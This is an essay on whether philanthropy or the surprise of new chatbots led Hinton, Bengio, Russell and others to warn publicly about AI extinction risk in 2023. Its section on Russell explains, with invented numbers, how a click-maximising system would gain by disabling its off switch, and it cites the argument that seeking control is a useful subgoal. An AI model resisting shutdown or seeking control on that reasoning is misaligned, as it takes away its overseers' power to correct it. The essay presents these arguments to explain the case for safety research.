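# Why senior AI academics voiced catastrophic-risk concern in 2023: philanthropy or the shock of new capabilities

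## The warnings of 2023 and the two explanations for them

In the first half of 2023, several of the most senior researchers in artificial intelligence began to warn publicly that advanced AI could kill or disempower a large part of humanity. The worry was decades old. A small circle of philosophers, programmers and donors had worked on it since the early 2000s, mostly without much notice from the people who built AI systems. People tend to explain the change in one of two ways. Some credit effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort and that has funded much work on AI risk. Others credit surprise at what new systems could do, namely ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022; GPT-4, the stronger model that followed; and PaLM, a language model from Google.

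### Who spoke, and when

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for their work on deep neural networks, the programs that learn from data and on which all modern chatbots are built. According to ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), Bengio was then a professor at the University of Montreal and scientific director of Mila, the machine-learning institute he founded there. Hinton was a professor at the University of Toronto and had also worked at Google since 2013. LeCun was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Facebook, now Meta.

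Their opinions carried weight partly because they had been right about neural networks when the idea was unfashionable. *Neural Net Worth*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that neural networks were in disrepute when Hinton started graduate work in 1972, and according to Time his thesis adviser urged him every week to try something else. Forty years later he and two students dominated ImageNet, an image-recognition competition, and the big technology companies bid for their services. By 2023 he and Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They were also warning against their own life's work. Stephen Hawking, Martin Rees and Elon Musk had all raised the alarm years earlier, but none of them was an AI expert, as Will Heaven pointed out in an MIT Technology Review article that Low (2023) reposted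 as *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*. However, being good at training neural networks doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects on the world, and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, came to the opposite conclusion.

The new models and the warnings came within months of each other. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Over the course of February 2023 Hinton had what Time calls a "slow eureka moment", when he began to suspect that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published the pause letter, which asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the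 organisers did not want to ban AI research in general or products already on the market. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) reported more than 30,000 signatures by September.

Hinton did not sign. When CBS News asked him that same month about the chances of AI wiping out humanity, he replied, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say" (Smithsonian Magazine, *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*). He gave Google notice in April. His departure became public on 1 May in a New York Times interview, *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, where he told Metz (2023) that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit.

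On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but LeCun did not. Two weeks later he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", as NDTV reported in *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity*.

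### Philanthropy or the systems themselves

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, makes the fullest scholarly case for the philanthropy explanation. It begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford a few years later. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wider public. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. From 2016 the main grantmaker was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, the largest EA-aligned funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. By 2023 it had made $330 million in grants for the field, which paid for academic work, conferences, fellowships and the training of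 young researchers.

On this view, a professor alarmed by a chatbot in early 2023 could turn to an existing literature, to students who had already read it, and to organisations with a letter to sign. The argument is strongest on what the researchers worried about. A startling chatbot could have made them anxious only about jobs, fraud or propaganda, so it doesn't fully explain why so many came to worry about human extinction.

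The rival explanation is a capability shock, in which seeing a system perform makes someone suddenly raise their estimate of what AI can do. Hinton described one in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would outstrip human intelligence. François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google who was critical of the extinction talk, told Heaven that people were taking AI seriously because they read a sudden jump in capabilities as a sign of more jumps to come. It also supports this explanation that the arguments had been in print for years but had persuaded few senior people. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory, compared the problem in 2015 to overpopulation on Mars. In June 2023 he said he was keeping "an open mind" because of the pace of development, though he still struggled to see how AI could cause extinction.

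The two explanations don't cover everything. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data and Society, suspected that the threat of regulation had pushed people to take a position, since talk of distant dangers burdens a company less than rules about present ones. That may fit some chief executives, but it fits Hinton badly, since he had just left his company, and Bengio worse, since he never took a job with a technology giant. The two explanations are also compatible. A hostile article in Fast Company Middle East combines them, arguing that ChatGPT appeared just as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was disgracing Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent EA donor, and that the anxiety ChatGPT caused gave the movement its chance to convince the world. Campos and Schiff emphasize money, but they also date the movement's entry into the mainstream from the release of ChatGPT.

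### Knowing, worrying and speaking

People who argue over credit for the warnings often conflate three outcomes that can occur years apart. *Exposure* means having encountered the arguments for AI risk, whether or not one was persuaded. *Catastrophic-risk concern* is the belief that advanced AI could plausibly kill or disempower a large part of humanity and that this calls for action now. *Public voice* means stating that concern openly, by signing a letter, giving interviews or testifying.

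Bengio knew about the topic long before he became concerned. He wrote in 2023 that he had been interested in it for about a decade (Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*), and he had read a draft of a 2019 book on the subject by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, yet he carried on with his research much as before. Other people were concerned but did not say so publicly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described the extinction statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had confided their fears only in private. Signers also did not always hold the belief that newspapers attributed to them. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, then explained two days after the statement's release (Schneier, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*) that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI deserved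 as much effort as future pandemics, "a really low bar". The number of signatures therefore measures how many people took a public position, and is only a rough measure of how many were concerned.

Concern also comes in degrees. According to the New Statesman, Hinton told an audience in Cambridge that spring that he had changed his mind a few months earlier, then added, "I still can't take this seriously, emotionally."

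Donors can reach a professor by several routes. They can fund his laboratory's research, support organisations that run letters and conferences, or create personal contacts, for instance by paying for the fellowship of a student who then talks to him or for a workshop where he meets a worried colleague. Contacts mainly affect exposure, and letters mainly affect public voice. The Center for AI Safety wrote on the page hosting its *Statement on AI Risk*, the extinction statement, that severe risks can be difficult to raise and that it hoped to create "common knowledge", meaning that each worried expert knows that others worry too, and knows that they know it. Nonprofits organised both of that spring's main statements, so donors may have helped people speak even when their concern came entirely from the machines. Research grants are the hardest to classify, because a grant may introduce a professor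 to the subject, go to one who was already worried, or pay for good technical work by someone who never worries.

### What would tell the explanations apart

If one cause did most of the work, four kinds of evidence should look different.

| | If philanthropy did most of the work | If the capability shock did most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Concern grows over years, in the wake of grants, meetings and books | Concern stays low despite years of exposure, then climbs within months of a striking system |
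| Reasons people give | Colleagues, students, books, workshops | Particular systems and what they could do |
| Researchers with funding or contacts, before any shock | Many already worried | Informed, and mostly calm |
| Researchers who saw the shock without funding or contacts | Few worry about catastrophe, though they may worry about bias or jobs | They turn about as often as colleagues with funding |

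The order of events is the easiest evidence to check. For private concern, it favours the shock of new capabilities, because Hinton and Bengio both say they changed their minds in the months after ChatGPT's release. The timing of public statements is less clear evidence. They clustered between March and May 2023, but so did the letters, so the chatbots, the invitations to sign, or both could explain the timing. Hinton's cautious answer to CBS in March is useful here because he was not being asked to sign a letter.

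The last row is the hardest to explain, because practically everyone in the field had tried ChatGPT by early 2023, so the shock alone cannot explain why Hinton and LeCun disagreed about the risk. Outreach did vary from person to person and might explain it, but so might temperament, employer, or a technical judgement about how far current methods can go. Funders also choose whom to support. If the researchers they funded later turn out to be more worried than the rest, the funding may have changed their views, or the funders may have picked people who were already partly convinced.

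It is just as hard to find anyone the outreach missed, because ideas spread without grants. At a conference in May 2023, Hinton warned that a capable system would discover that gaining more control is a good subgoal, since control helps with nearly every other goal (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). Bostrom had made that argument at length in *Superintelligence*. Hinton may have picked it up from other people's discussions or worked it out himself, which would not have been hard for him, and the talk alone is not enough to tell which.

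The table also allows for a mixed result, in which philanthropy and new capabilities raised concern only in combination. In that case, researchers with philanthropic funding would have known the arguments about catastrophic risk before 2022 without being alarmed, researchers without exposure to philanthropy would have been impressed by ChatGPT without fearing extinction, and only those influenced by both would have become concerned.

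### The trouble with asking people why they changed their minds

Much of the evidence about individuals is their own testimony, which tends to understate the influence of philanthropy. Scientists are expected to change their minds in response to new results, but one who credits a donor's outreach programme sounds gullible or bought. People will therefore tend to credit the evidence over the persuaders, often sincerely. They may also not know that philanthropy was involved. A professor remembers the student who kept raising the subject over lunch, but has no reason to remember who paid for the student's fellowship. Silence about donors is therefore weak evidence that donors didn't matter. Donors and organisers tend to overstate philanthropy's influence because they have spending to justify.

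People also tend to retell a change of mind that took months, with relapses and half-beliefs, as a single moment, and interviewers in May 2023 were asking about chatbots, which may have shaped the accounts they heard. Within a few days, Hinton gave several reasons for leaving Google, so a reader of only one interview would get a simplified account. He cited his age and his change of mind, and DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he wrote on Twitter that he wanted to talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google". These reasons are broadly compatible, since the change of mind concerns what he believed and leaving the company concerns what he felt free to say.

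In August 2023, Bengio himself wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that cognitive biases were most likely still at work in his own thinking, and he asked people on both sides to watch for confirmation bias and self-serving bias. He also disowned a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work, so journalists also tidy up some of these accounts. His own account is less flattering than most. He admits that he had looked the other way, and that he first responded to ChatGPT by hunting for its failures. He also credits Russell with making him more aware of the risk. Admissions like these deserve more trust than a clean conversion story, as do remarks made before the outcome was known and records such as dated grants and signatures.

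Even perfect testimony would not show what the witness would have thought if the past had gone differently. Answering that means estimating *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the cause in question. Campos and Schiff give the example of Alice, a researcher who receives a grant. If ten other teams are pursuing the same line of work, they would probably have found her results anyway, so the grant's impact is small however good her papers are. Similarly, if a professor would have changed his mind by the autumn of 2023 unaided, the student or book that persuaded him in the spring only brought the change forward by a few months. A few months can matter if they determine who is available to sign a letter or testify while governments are paying attention.

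The effects of the two causes are especially hard to separate because the causes may not be independent. Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT and GPT-4. Campos and Schiff report that some critics inside the movement think the grant contributed substantially to OpenAI's success and so sped up AI progress. If the critics are right, philanthropy helped to produce the shock as well as the ideas for interpreting it. The defence is that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps slightly earlier. In that case, the grant changed little about the technology and may have bought some influence over how the company handled safety.

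## Stuart Russell: concern that came before the grants and before GPT-4

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist whose book Bengio read in draft, publicly warned about AI years before the large grants and the chatbots. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook from which much of the field learned the subject. Philanthropy can't have created a concern he already had, so his case is useful for examining what other effects it might have had.

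### From a textbook section to a public warning

Russell writes in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, that the idea came to him from a novel. Soon after he moved to Berkeley in the 1980s, he read David Lodge's *Small World*, in which a young literary theorist confuses a panel of famous critics by asking what would follow if everyone agreed with them. Russell thought the leaders of AI would do no better if someone asked them, "What if you succeed?" He and Norvig used a version of that question as the title of the closing section of their textbook, first published in 1995. The section raised good and bad outcomes and came to no firm conclusion.

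For nearly twenty years, then, Russell seems to have known about the risk without being concerned by it. He writes that by 2010 many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but few of them were mainstream AI researchers. By 2013 he had become convinced that the issue was possibly the most important question facing humanity.

That November he tried out the idea at an art gallery in south London, before an audience of mostly retired people. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including extinction, immortality and a visit from aliens. He argued that the biggest would be superintelligent AI, meaning machines far more capable than people, because it could bring about several of the others. He said there would be pandemonium if aliens announced that they would arrive in thirty to fifty years, yet hardly anyone was reacting to the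 prospect of superintelligence. The following April he reused the talk's central line in a Huffington Post article that he wrote with Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek about the film *Transcendence*. He dates his public commitment from that article.

Russell set out his reasons in *Of myths and moonshine*, published in November 2014 on Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate large questions. "Moonshine" comes from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who used the word to dismiss atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used the episode to argue that confident predictions of "never" deserve little trust. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute, reported the essay in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). Russell held that a convincing argument for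 a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" that AI will end the world is enough to justify work on the risk, without proof that it will.

The dates are well documented, but the cause of the change in 2013 is not, and Russell names no event or person that convinced him. Progress in the field is one possible cause. He dates the first dramatic successes of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to around 2011, and Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) reported that faster progress had made his old worries more urgent. He described a program that, given only the screen and the score, had learned within hours to play Atari games better than people. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," he said. But journals and newspapers covered that result after he had gone public, so it can only have strengthened his view.

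The other possibility is that outsiders' arguments persuaded Russell. In his essay on Edge, he credited Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with explaining how a capable machine with the wrong values could end the species. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, after the gallery talk, but both men had published versions of the argument earlier. Russell also knew the people working on the problem. By May 2014, he sat with Hawking and Tegmark on the Cambridge centre's advisory board, according to the University of Cambridge (2014). The article he wrote with Hawking and colleagues named that centre, Bostrom's institute and two others as places doing serious work. Donors had helped sustain some of these small institutes, so philanthropy may have contributed a little to his exposure by supporting people whose ideas he then judged for himself.

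### Where the money falls

In January 2015 Russell drafted, and was the first to sign, an open letter asking for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". He thereby helped to bring about the Future of Life Institute's grant programme, for which Elon Musk, who also signed the letter, gave $10 million. About 300 research groups had applied by the end of March, and the institute chose 37 teams, with most projects due to start by September (Future of Life Institute, *$11M AI safety research program launched*). Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought there were more good proposals than money to fund them. Russell received $342,727, his first funding for safety research, to work on machines that infer what people want from what they do (Future of Life Institute, *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*).

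The much larger grant came in August 2016, when Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Russell's direction. Its stated reasons are the best single piece of evidence on whether his concern came before the funding. Open Philanthropy said that Russell seemed more focused on reducing the risks it cared about than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of, and it also cited his good reputation and skill as a communicator. The remark about his focus deserves more weight than most donors' accounts of their own grants, because a funder that wanted credit for changing a professor's views would be unlikely to write it.

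The rest of Open Philanthropy's case for the grant was about other researchers, and it didn't expect Russell to change his mind. It expected a centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it, and to give those already committed more time for it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish the subject as a normal part of machine learning.

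So Russell is a clear case of a funder picking someone who was already convinced. His worry attracted the grant.

### Why a fixed objective is dangerous

*Human Compatible* matters to the story of 2023 mainly because its argument later reached other academics. Russell begins with the field's definition of intelligence, under which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Engineers therefore write down an objective, such as a score to raise or an error to reduce, and build a system that pursues it as well as possible. Russell calls this approach the "standard model". Control theory, economics and statistics use it too.

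People rarely manage to write down everything they care about, so a powerful optimiser will deliver what they specified at the expense of what they left out, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made this point about machines in 1960, after he saw a program learn to play checkers far better than the man who wrote it. Russell also argued in his lecture slides that the machine will tend to keep itself running and acquire more resources, the same subgoal argument that Hinton used in 2023. Anyone who tries to correct the objective or switch the machine off is then an obstacle to its goal.

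Russell's own example is the software that chooses what people see on social media to maximize clicks. Its designers expect it to learn what users like, but it can also get more clicks by making users' views more extreme, which makes them more predictable. He blames such software for many things, including the resurgence of fascism. The evidence doesn't support blaming it for that much, but the mechanism he describes doesn't depend on that claim.

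Now suppose a far more capable version of the same software can get 100 clicks per user each month by pushing people towards extremes (the numbers here are invented). The engineers don't like this, and there is a 50% chance that they will shut it down. Its expected total is 50 clicks if it leaves its off switch alone and 100 if it disables the switch. The engineers' wishes don't appear in its objective, so disabling the switch is the better move, even though the system has no fear of death and no ill will towards them.

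Russell's remedy is to build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, and which start out unsure what those preferences are. Such a machine might estimate that a plan has a 70% chance of doing people 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing them 10 units of harm. If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected benefit is 7 minus 3, or 4. If it leaves the switch alone and people stop the plan whenever it would be harmful, the expected benefit is 7, so the machine better achieves its aim by letting people stop it.

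The example also shows where the remedy could fail. A machine that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by deferring, so it has to stay uncertain as it learns. People also have to judge reasonably well. If they make the wrong call 30% of the time, the benefit of deferring falls from 7 to 4, which is what the machine would get by ignoring them. And people disagree about what is good. Russell told Quanta Magazine that conflicts of values were an "intrinsic problem", and that he didn't know whether more intelligent systems would need ever more accurate accounts of human values.

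Russell's theory also doesn't closely match the systems that alarmed people in 2023. Engineers train a chatbot on enormous amounts of text and then adjust its behaviour, rather than writing in an objective like "satisfy human preferences", so it is hard to determine what the chatbot ends up pursuing, if anything. This may weaken Russell's argument, since a chatbot isn't obviously the single-minded optimiser he describes, or it may make the problem worse, since nobody chose the objective.

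Russell's argument does not depend on a machine being conscious or malevolent, which probably helped it with academics who had dismissed the science-fiction version. Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner known for his work on causal reasoning, wrote in his endorsement that Russell's book had made him "a convert" to Russell's concerns, and he contrasted Russell with "outside alarmists and futurists". People write endorsements to sell books, so this is modest evidence, but it shows a senior researcher crediting both the argument and Russell's standing three years before ChatGPT.

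### What the grants added

The money most clearly affected staffing. The 2016 grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, and Russell expected the centre to spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year. His other research funds were about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of that money was already committed. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce such a centre without substantial new funding, and it knew of no other likely funder in the near future.

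Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation, the American government's main funder of basic research, for a grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the result because the competition was stiff and the decision was months away. Without Open Philanthropy's grant, the centre would have started somewhat later and smaller if he had won the government money, and might not have existed if he had lost. Good Ventures, the foundation that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's money, later recorded a further $200,000 for graduate students and postdocs (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, 2019) and a renewal of nearly $12 million in 2021.

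It is harder to say how much time the grants gave Russell himself. Before the centre existed, he was already working on how machines could learn human values and had described the approach to Quanta in detail. According to the magazine article *AI and Uncertainty*, the underlying idea came to him earlier still, on the Paris Metro one winter evening in 2014. He was on his way to a choir rehearsal, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, and thought that AI should support moments like that one, which nobody could write down as an objective.

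*Human Compatible* would probably have appeared without the grants, though it might have been a thinner book. In the acknowledgements to the German edition (2020), Russell says that his literary agent, John Brockman, encouraged him to write it. Brockman also founded Edge, which had published the 2014 essay containing the warning that takes up the first half of the book's argument. The remedy owes more to philanthropy. Russell says he developed the main technical ideas with members of the Berkeley centre, and he thanks Open Philanthropy for funding it generously. Some of those colleagues, such as Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths, were already Berkeley professors and might have worked with him anyway. Others he names were young researchers, and the centre existed partly to support such people.

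Philanthropy did less for the book's reach than one might expect. Open Philanthropy paid a publicity firm $17,000 to promote it. The grant investigator, Daniel Dewey, had earlier written a paper on research priorities with Russell and Tegmark while at Bostrom's institute. That sum could pay for some interviews, but Russell's authority came from having written the standard AI textbook. Scott Alexander made this point in *Book Review* (2020) on his blog Slate Star Codex, calling the book important as an artifact because it proved that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing books about. *Superintelligence* had played that role earlier, but its author was a philosopher.

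### After GPT-4

Russell already saw the danger before GPT-4, and he used its release to call for something new. In 2014 he had written that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, which seemed to him "both infeasible and misdirected", according to a quotation published by the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2023 he signed the pause letter. In an interview that Sharma (2025) later published for the World Economic Forum, he explained that the technology was moving very fast while governments move slowly, so a pause on more powerful models would let regulation catch up. The two positions are compatible, since the letter did not seek to restrict basic research, but his emphasis had moved from what researchers should aim for to what governments should require.

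His sense of urgency seems to have grown as well. In the first chapter of *Human Compatible* he called it "quite unlikely" that AI would reach its long-term goals within a few years. When Penguin reissued the book in 2023, he added an afterword on developments since 2019. In December 2025 he appeared on a popular podcast, in an episode advertised as covering why governments won't regulate and how human-level AI could replace people by 2030 (The Diary Of CEO, *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, 2025). Podcast blurbs often exaggerate, so the 2030 date may reflect the producers' emphasis rather than his own forecast. The description also mentions his "gorilla problem", which compares humanity's position under superintelligence with that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on a more intelligent species. He had raised the same worry at the gallery in 2013.

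## Bengio before 2023: a student, a conference, a $2.4 million grant and a book

Yoshua Bengio was in contact with people who feared an AI catastrophe for about ten years before he came to share their fear. One of his students argued with him about it. By one account, a Future of Life Institute conference changed his view. Open Philanthropy paid his laboratory to do safety research, and he read a draft of Russell's case for concern. If philanthropy and outreach were enough to alarm a senior academic, they should have alarmed Bengio well before ChatGPT.

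### A worried student in Montreal

The student was David Krueger, who later initiated the extinction statement and is now a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal and Mila. In 2026 he told Canadian parliamentarians that he learned about deep learning in 2012 from Hinton's online lectures and realised it might produce superintelligent AI within a few decades. He was already concerned that such a system could cause human extinction when he went to Montreal to study under Bengio. He hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that "nobody was really thinking about it".

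Krueger started his master's degree in 2013 and kept fairly quiet at first. He recalls a labmate asking over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI. He answered that it would eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

The argument came into the open after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 and the press published simplified versions of its case. As Krueger remembers it, Bengio attributed the worries to people reading too much science fiction. Bengio played down the worries on Radio Canada, then posted the interview to the laboratory's mailing list with an article criticising the open letter that Russell had drafted for the Future of Life Institute. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread drew 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In conversation around that time, Bengio pointed out that whales have bigger brains than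 humans and aren't superintelligent.

The whale example is meant to show that size alone doesn't produce intelligence. It's a reasonable reply to anyone who expects a network to become superintelligent just by growing, but it doesn't address what a superintelligent system would do if someone built one by other means. A later system could also undermine it, and Bengio came to think that GPT-4 differed from its predecessors mainly in computing power and training.

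Bengio remembers being less involved than this. He told the journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, that he first came across the idea of extinction from AI about a decade earlier, which would be around when Krueger arrived. He supervised Krueger's master's degree, and his colleague Aaron Courville supervised the doctorate that followed. Bengio said Krueger was "very concerned", but he "didn't really pay too much attention". He thought the danger was so far away that there was little anyone could do about it, and that many benefits would arrive first.

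These accounts agree that Krueger did not persuade Bengio, but Bengio wrote eleven messages about the subject, so he had paid it some attention. He seems to have understood the arguments well enough to dispute them, and later to have forgotten how much he disputed them. So in his case the shock of new capabilities changed his answer to a question he had already argued about.

Krueger's position as a student may also have limited his influence. He told the parliamentarians that for most of his career extinction from AI was a taboo subject, and that researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. A student who kept raising it could make the subject familiar in one laboratory but could do little to improve its standing in the field.

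Effective altruists don't appear to have funded the arguments of those early years. Krueger traces his interest in advanced AI to a college acquaintance who admired the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and his alarm to Hinton's course. But he had ties to the movement by 2017. A forum thread from that summer, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, describes him as working with 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist career-advice organisation, to help people enter AI safety.

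Naik's preliminary database of donations lists £5,710 from a programme called Effective Altruism Grants for "initial research in Machine Learning" at Mila. The entry doesn't name the researcher, but the description fits a newcomer better than Krueger, who had been in Montreal for four years. The grant also dates from 2017, at least two years after the mailing-list argument.

Philanthropy may still have affected the discussion through Bostrom, whose book started it and whose institute relied partly on donors. Krueger thinks other AI researchers engaged with the subject only because press coverage made them feel they had to defend themselves. So Bengio's early exposure came from a student with his own reasons for worrying and from Bostrom's book, which annoyed AI researchers.

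### The 2015 letter and the grants that followed

The open letter that divided Bengio's laboratory called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". *Timeline of AI safety* places it in the same year as a conference in Puerto Rico and the founding of OpenAI, when AI safety was becoming more mainstream. Signing the letter did not commit anyone to a belief about extinction. Krueger complained to the mailing list that the research agenda published with the letter lacked urgency, probably on purpose, so that more people would support it.

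The agenda included a version of the argument about off switches that Russell later made in his book, but listed it as one research problem among others, and a researcher could sign the letter because he wanted better engineering. The 2015 signatures are therefore evidence that researchers had been exposed to the argument, but much weaker evidence that it worried them, even for the most famous signatories.

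The grant round that followed gives a better idea of what philanthropy achieved in those years, because one of its funders, Open Philanthropy, published a fairly candid review. Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 to the round. After the projects had run for a year and a half, it used its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) to try to work out what that money had changed.

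About eight of the 37 funded projects had been below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Six of the eight had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. The institute might have funded some of the eight anyway by cutting other grants, so even they were an imperfect measure of Open Philanthropy's impact.

Open Philanthropy also influenced which proposals won. Its scientific adviser Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the review panel and pressed for eleven proposals to advance to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy thought that without him the panel would probably have dropped those four early.

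Open Philanthropy was more cautious about its effect on the field as a whole. The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in. Open Philanthropy believed the round had prompted researchers in neighbouring areas to consider safety work and had made such work look more legitimate. But it judged that its own marginal effect on these benefits was "probably relatively small", because the round would have gone ahead without its money. The estimate is more believable because donors rarely play down their own grants, but it covers only Open Philanthropy's share and not the larger sum from Musk.

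Open Philanthropy was surprised to find that many of the grants were for about $60,000 a year over three years, less than it expected one graduate student to cost. Grants of that size can support a student or a workshop but give a senior professor little reason to change direction. Another eight grants went to people and organisations within effective altruism, who would probably have done similar work anyway.

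The letter may have achieved things that the grants did not. An official at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him might have more influence over government funders than it had expected.

Open Philanthropy had also grown more worried that some applicants were relabeling work they would have done anyway as AI safety research. Three months later it announced its much larger grant to Mila, where the same problem could arise.

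### What observers saw in 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California. The evidence that it influenced Bengio comes from a commenter in the forum thread about the Mila grant, who had spoken to him at a conference three years earlier and found him "pretty dismissive of the whole issue". The commenter now saw "a pretty large change of mind" and wrote that the institute's conference that year "seems to have changed his mind", which implies that Bengio attended.

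Another commenter instead credited Krueger, who they said was running AI safety meetups at Mila and had "played a significant role in getting Yoshua Bengio more interested in safety". Open Philanthropy had also spoken with Bengio and several of his students during its outreach to machine-learning researchers. Because Bengio encountered a conference, a persistent student and an interested funder at about the same time, it is hard to tell which mattered most, and they probably reinforced each other.

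Unlike most of the evidence about Bengio, these comments were written without knowledge of the concern he would voice in 2023. Their description of him as dismissive in 2014 also matches Krueger's memory of the mailing list. But the commenters were guessing at causes, and they belonged to a community that was delighted to see such an eminent researcher take an interest. They also described him only as "more interested in safety", and a person can become interested in a research problem without thinking that it threatens anyone soon.

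### The $2.4 million grant

Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) explains its grant to Mila of $2.4 million over four years. Of this, $1.6 million went to Bengio and his co-investigators at the University of Montreal, and $800,000 to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, McGill University professors who were associate members of Mila.

At the time, Open Philanthropy's main aims in AI were to increase the amount of good technical research on safety and the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks. Mila suited the second aim especially well. Many of the field's most talented researchers spent time in Bengio's laboratory before moving to other universities or companies, so a safety project there could reach people who would later work across the field. The funder expected Bengio to become a valuable member of the safety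 research community and to encourage his laboratory to take part in it. It also wanted his students to be free to explore their own ideas and discuss them with its advisers and other grantees.

Mila did not badly need the money. Open Philanthropy had the impression that the institute was "already fairly well-funded" and had only a limited ability to use more. Bengio said he could productively spend another $400,000 a year on safety research, and Open Philanthropy gave him the full amount. Pineau and Precup estimated they could use $200,000 a year and received it. Russell's centre at Berkeley had depended far more on its grant.

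A grant to a well-funded laboratory can change less than its size suggests, because the laboratory can move its other money around. Suppose Bengio's group would have spent $150,000 a year on safety-related work anyway (an invented figure). It could pay for that work from the grant and spend the freed $150,000 on something else, so safety research would rise by $250,000 a year, although the grant provided $400,000 a year. If the group relabelled some existing work as safety research, the real increase would be smaller still. But if the grant persuaded students to take up a subject they would otherwise have ignored, its effect could be larger than the budget implies.

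Bengio had presented several possible research directions. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers thought some of them quite likely to be valuable but had reservations about others. Open Philanthropy was not especially concerned, since it expected researchers in a new field to disagree. It left Bengio free to choose his projects and said it would consider the grant worthwhile even if he did exactly what he had proposed.

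The funder planned a visit to Montreal, a conversation after six months and further conversations every year. It would decide in 2020 whether to renew the grant. Renewal was likely if the research was going well and the two sides better understood why it was valuable. If Bengio spent half or more of the money on directions that the funder didn't find promising, it would probably decline to renew. The renewal criteria therefore concerned agreement about research and didn't include whether Bengio had become more worried.

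### What became of the money

The grant's public page describes the plan but not the results, and the funder promised notes only for yearly conversations that warranted them. The later grants give some indication of how the relationship went.

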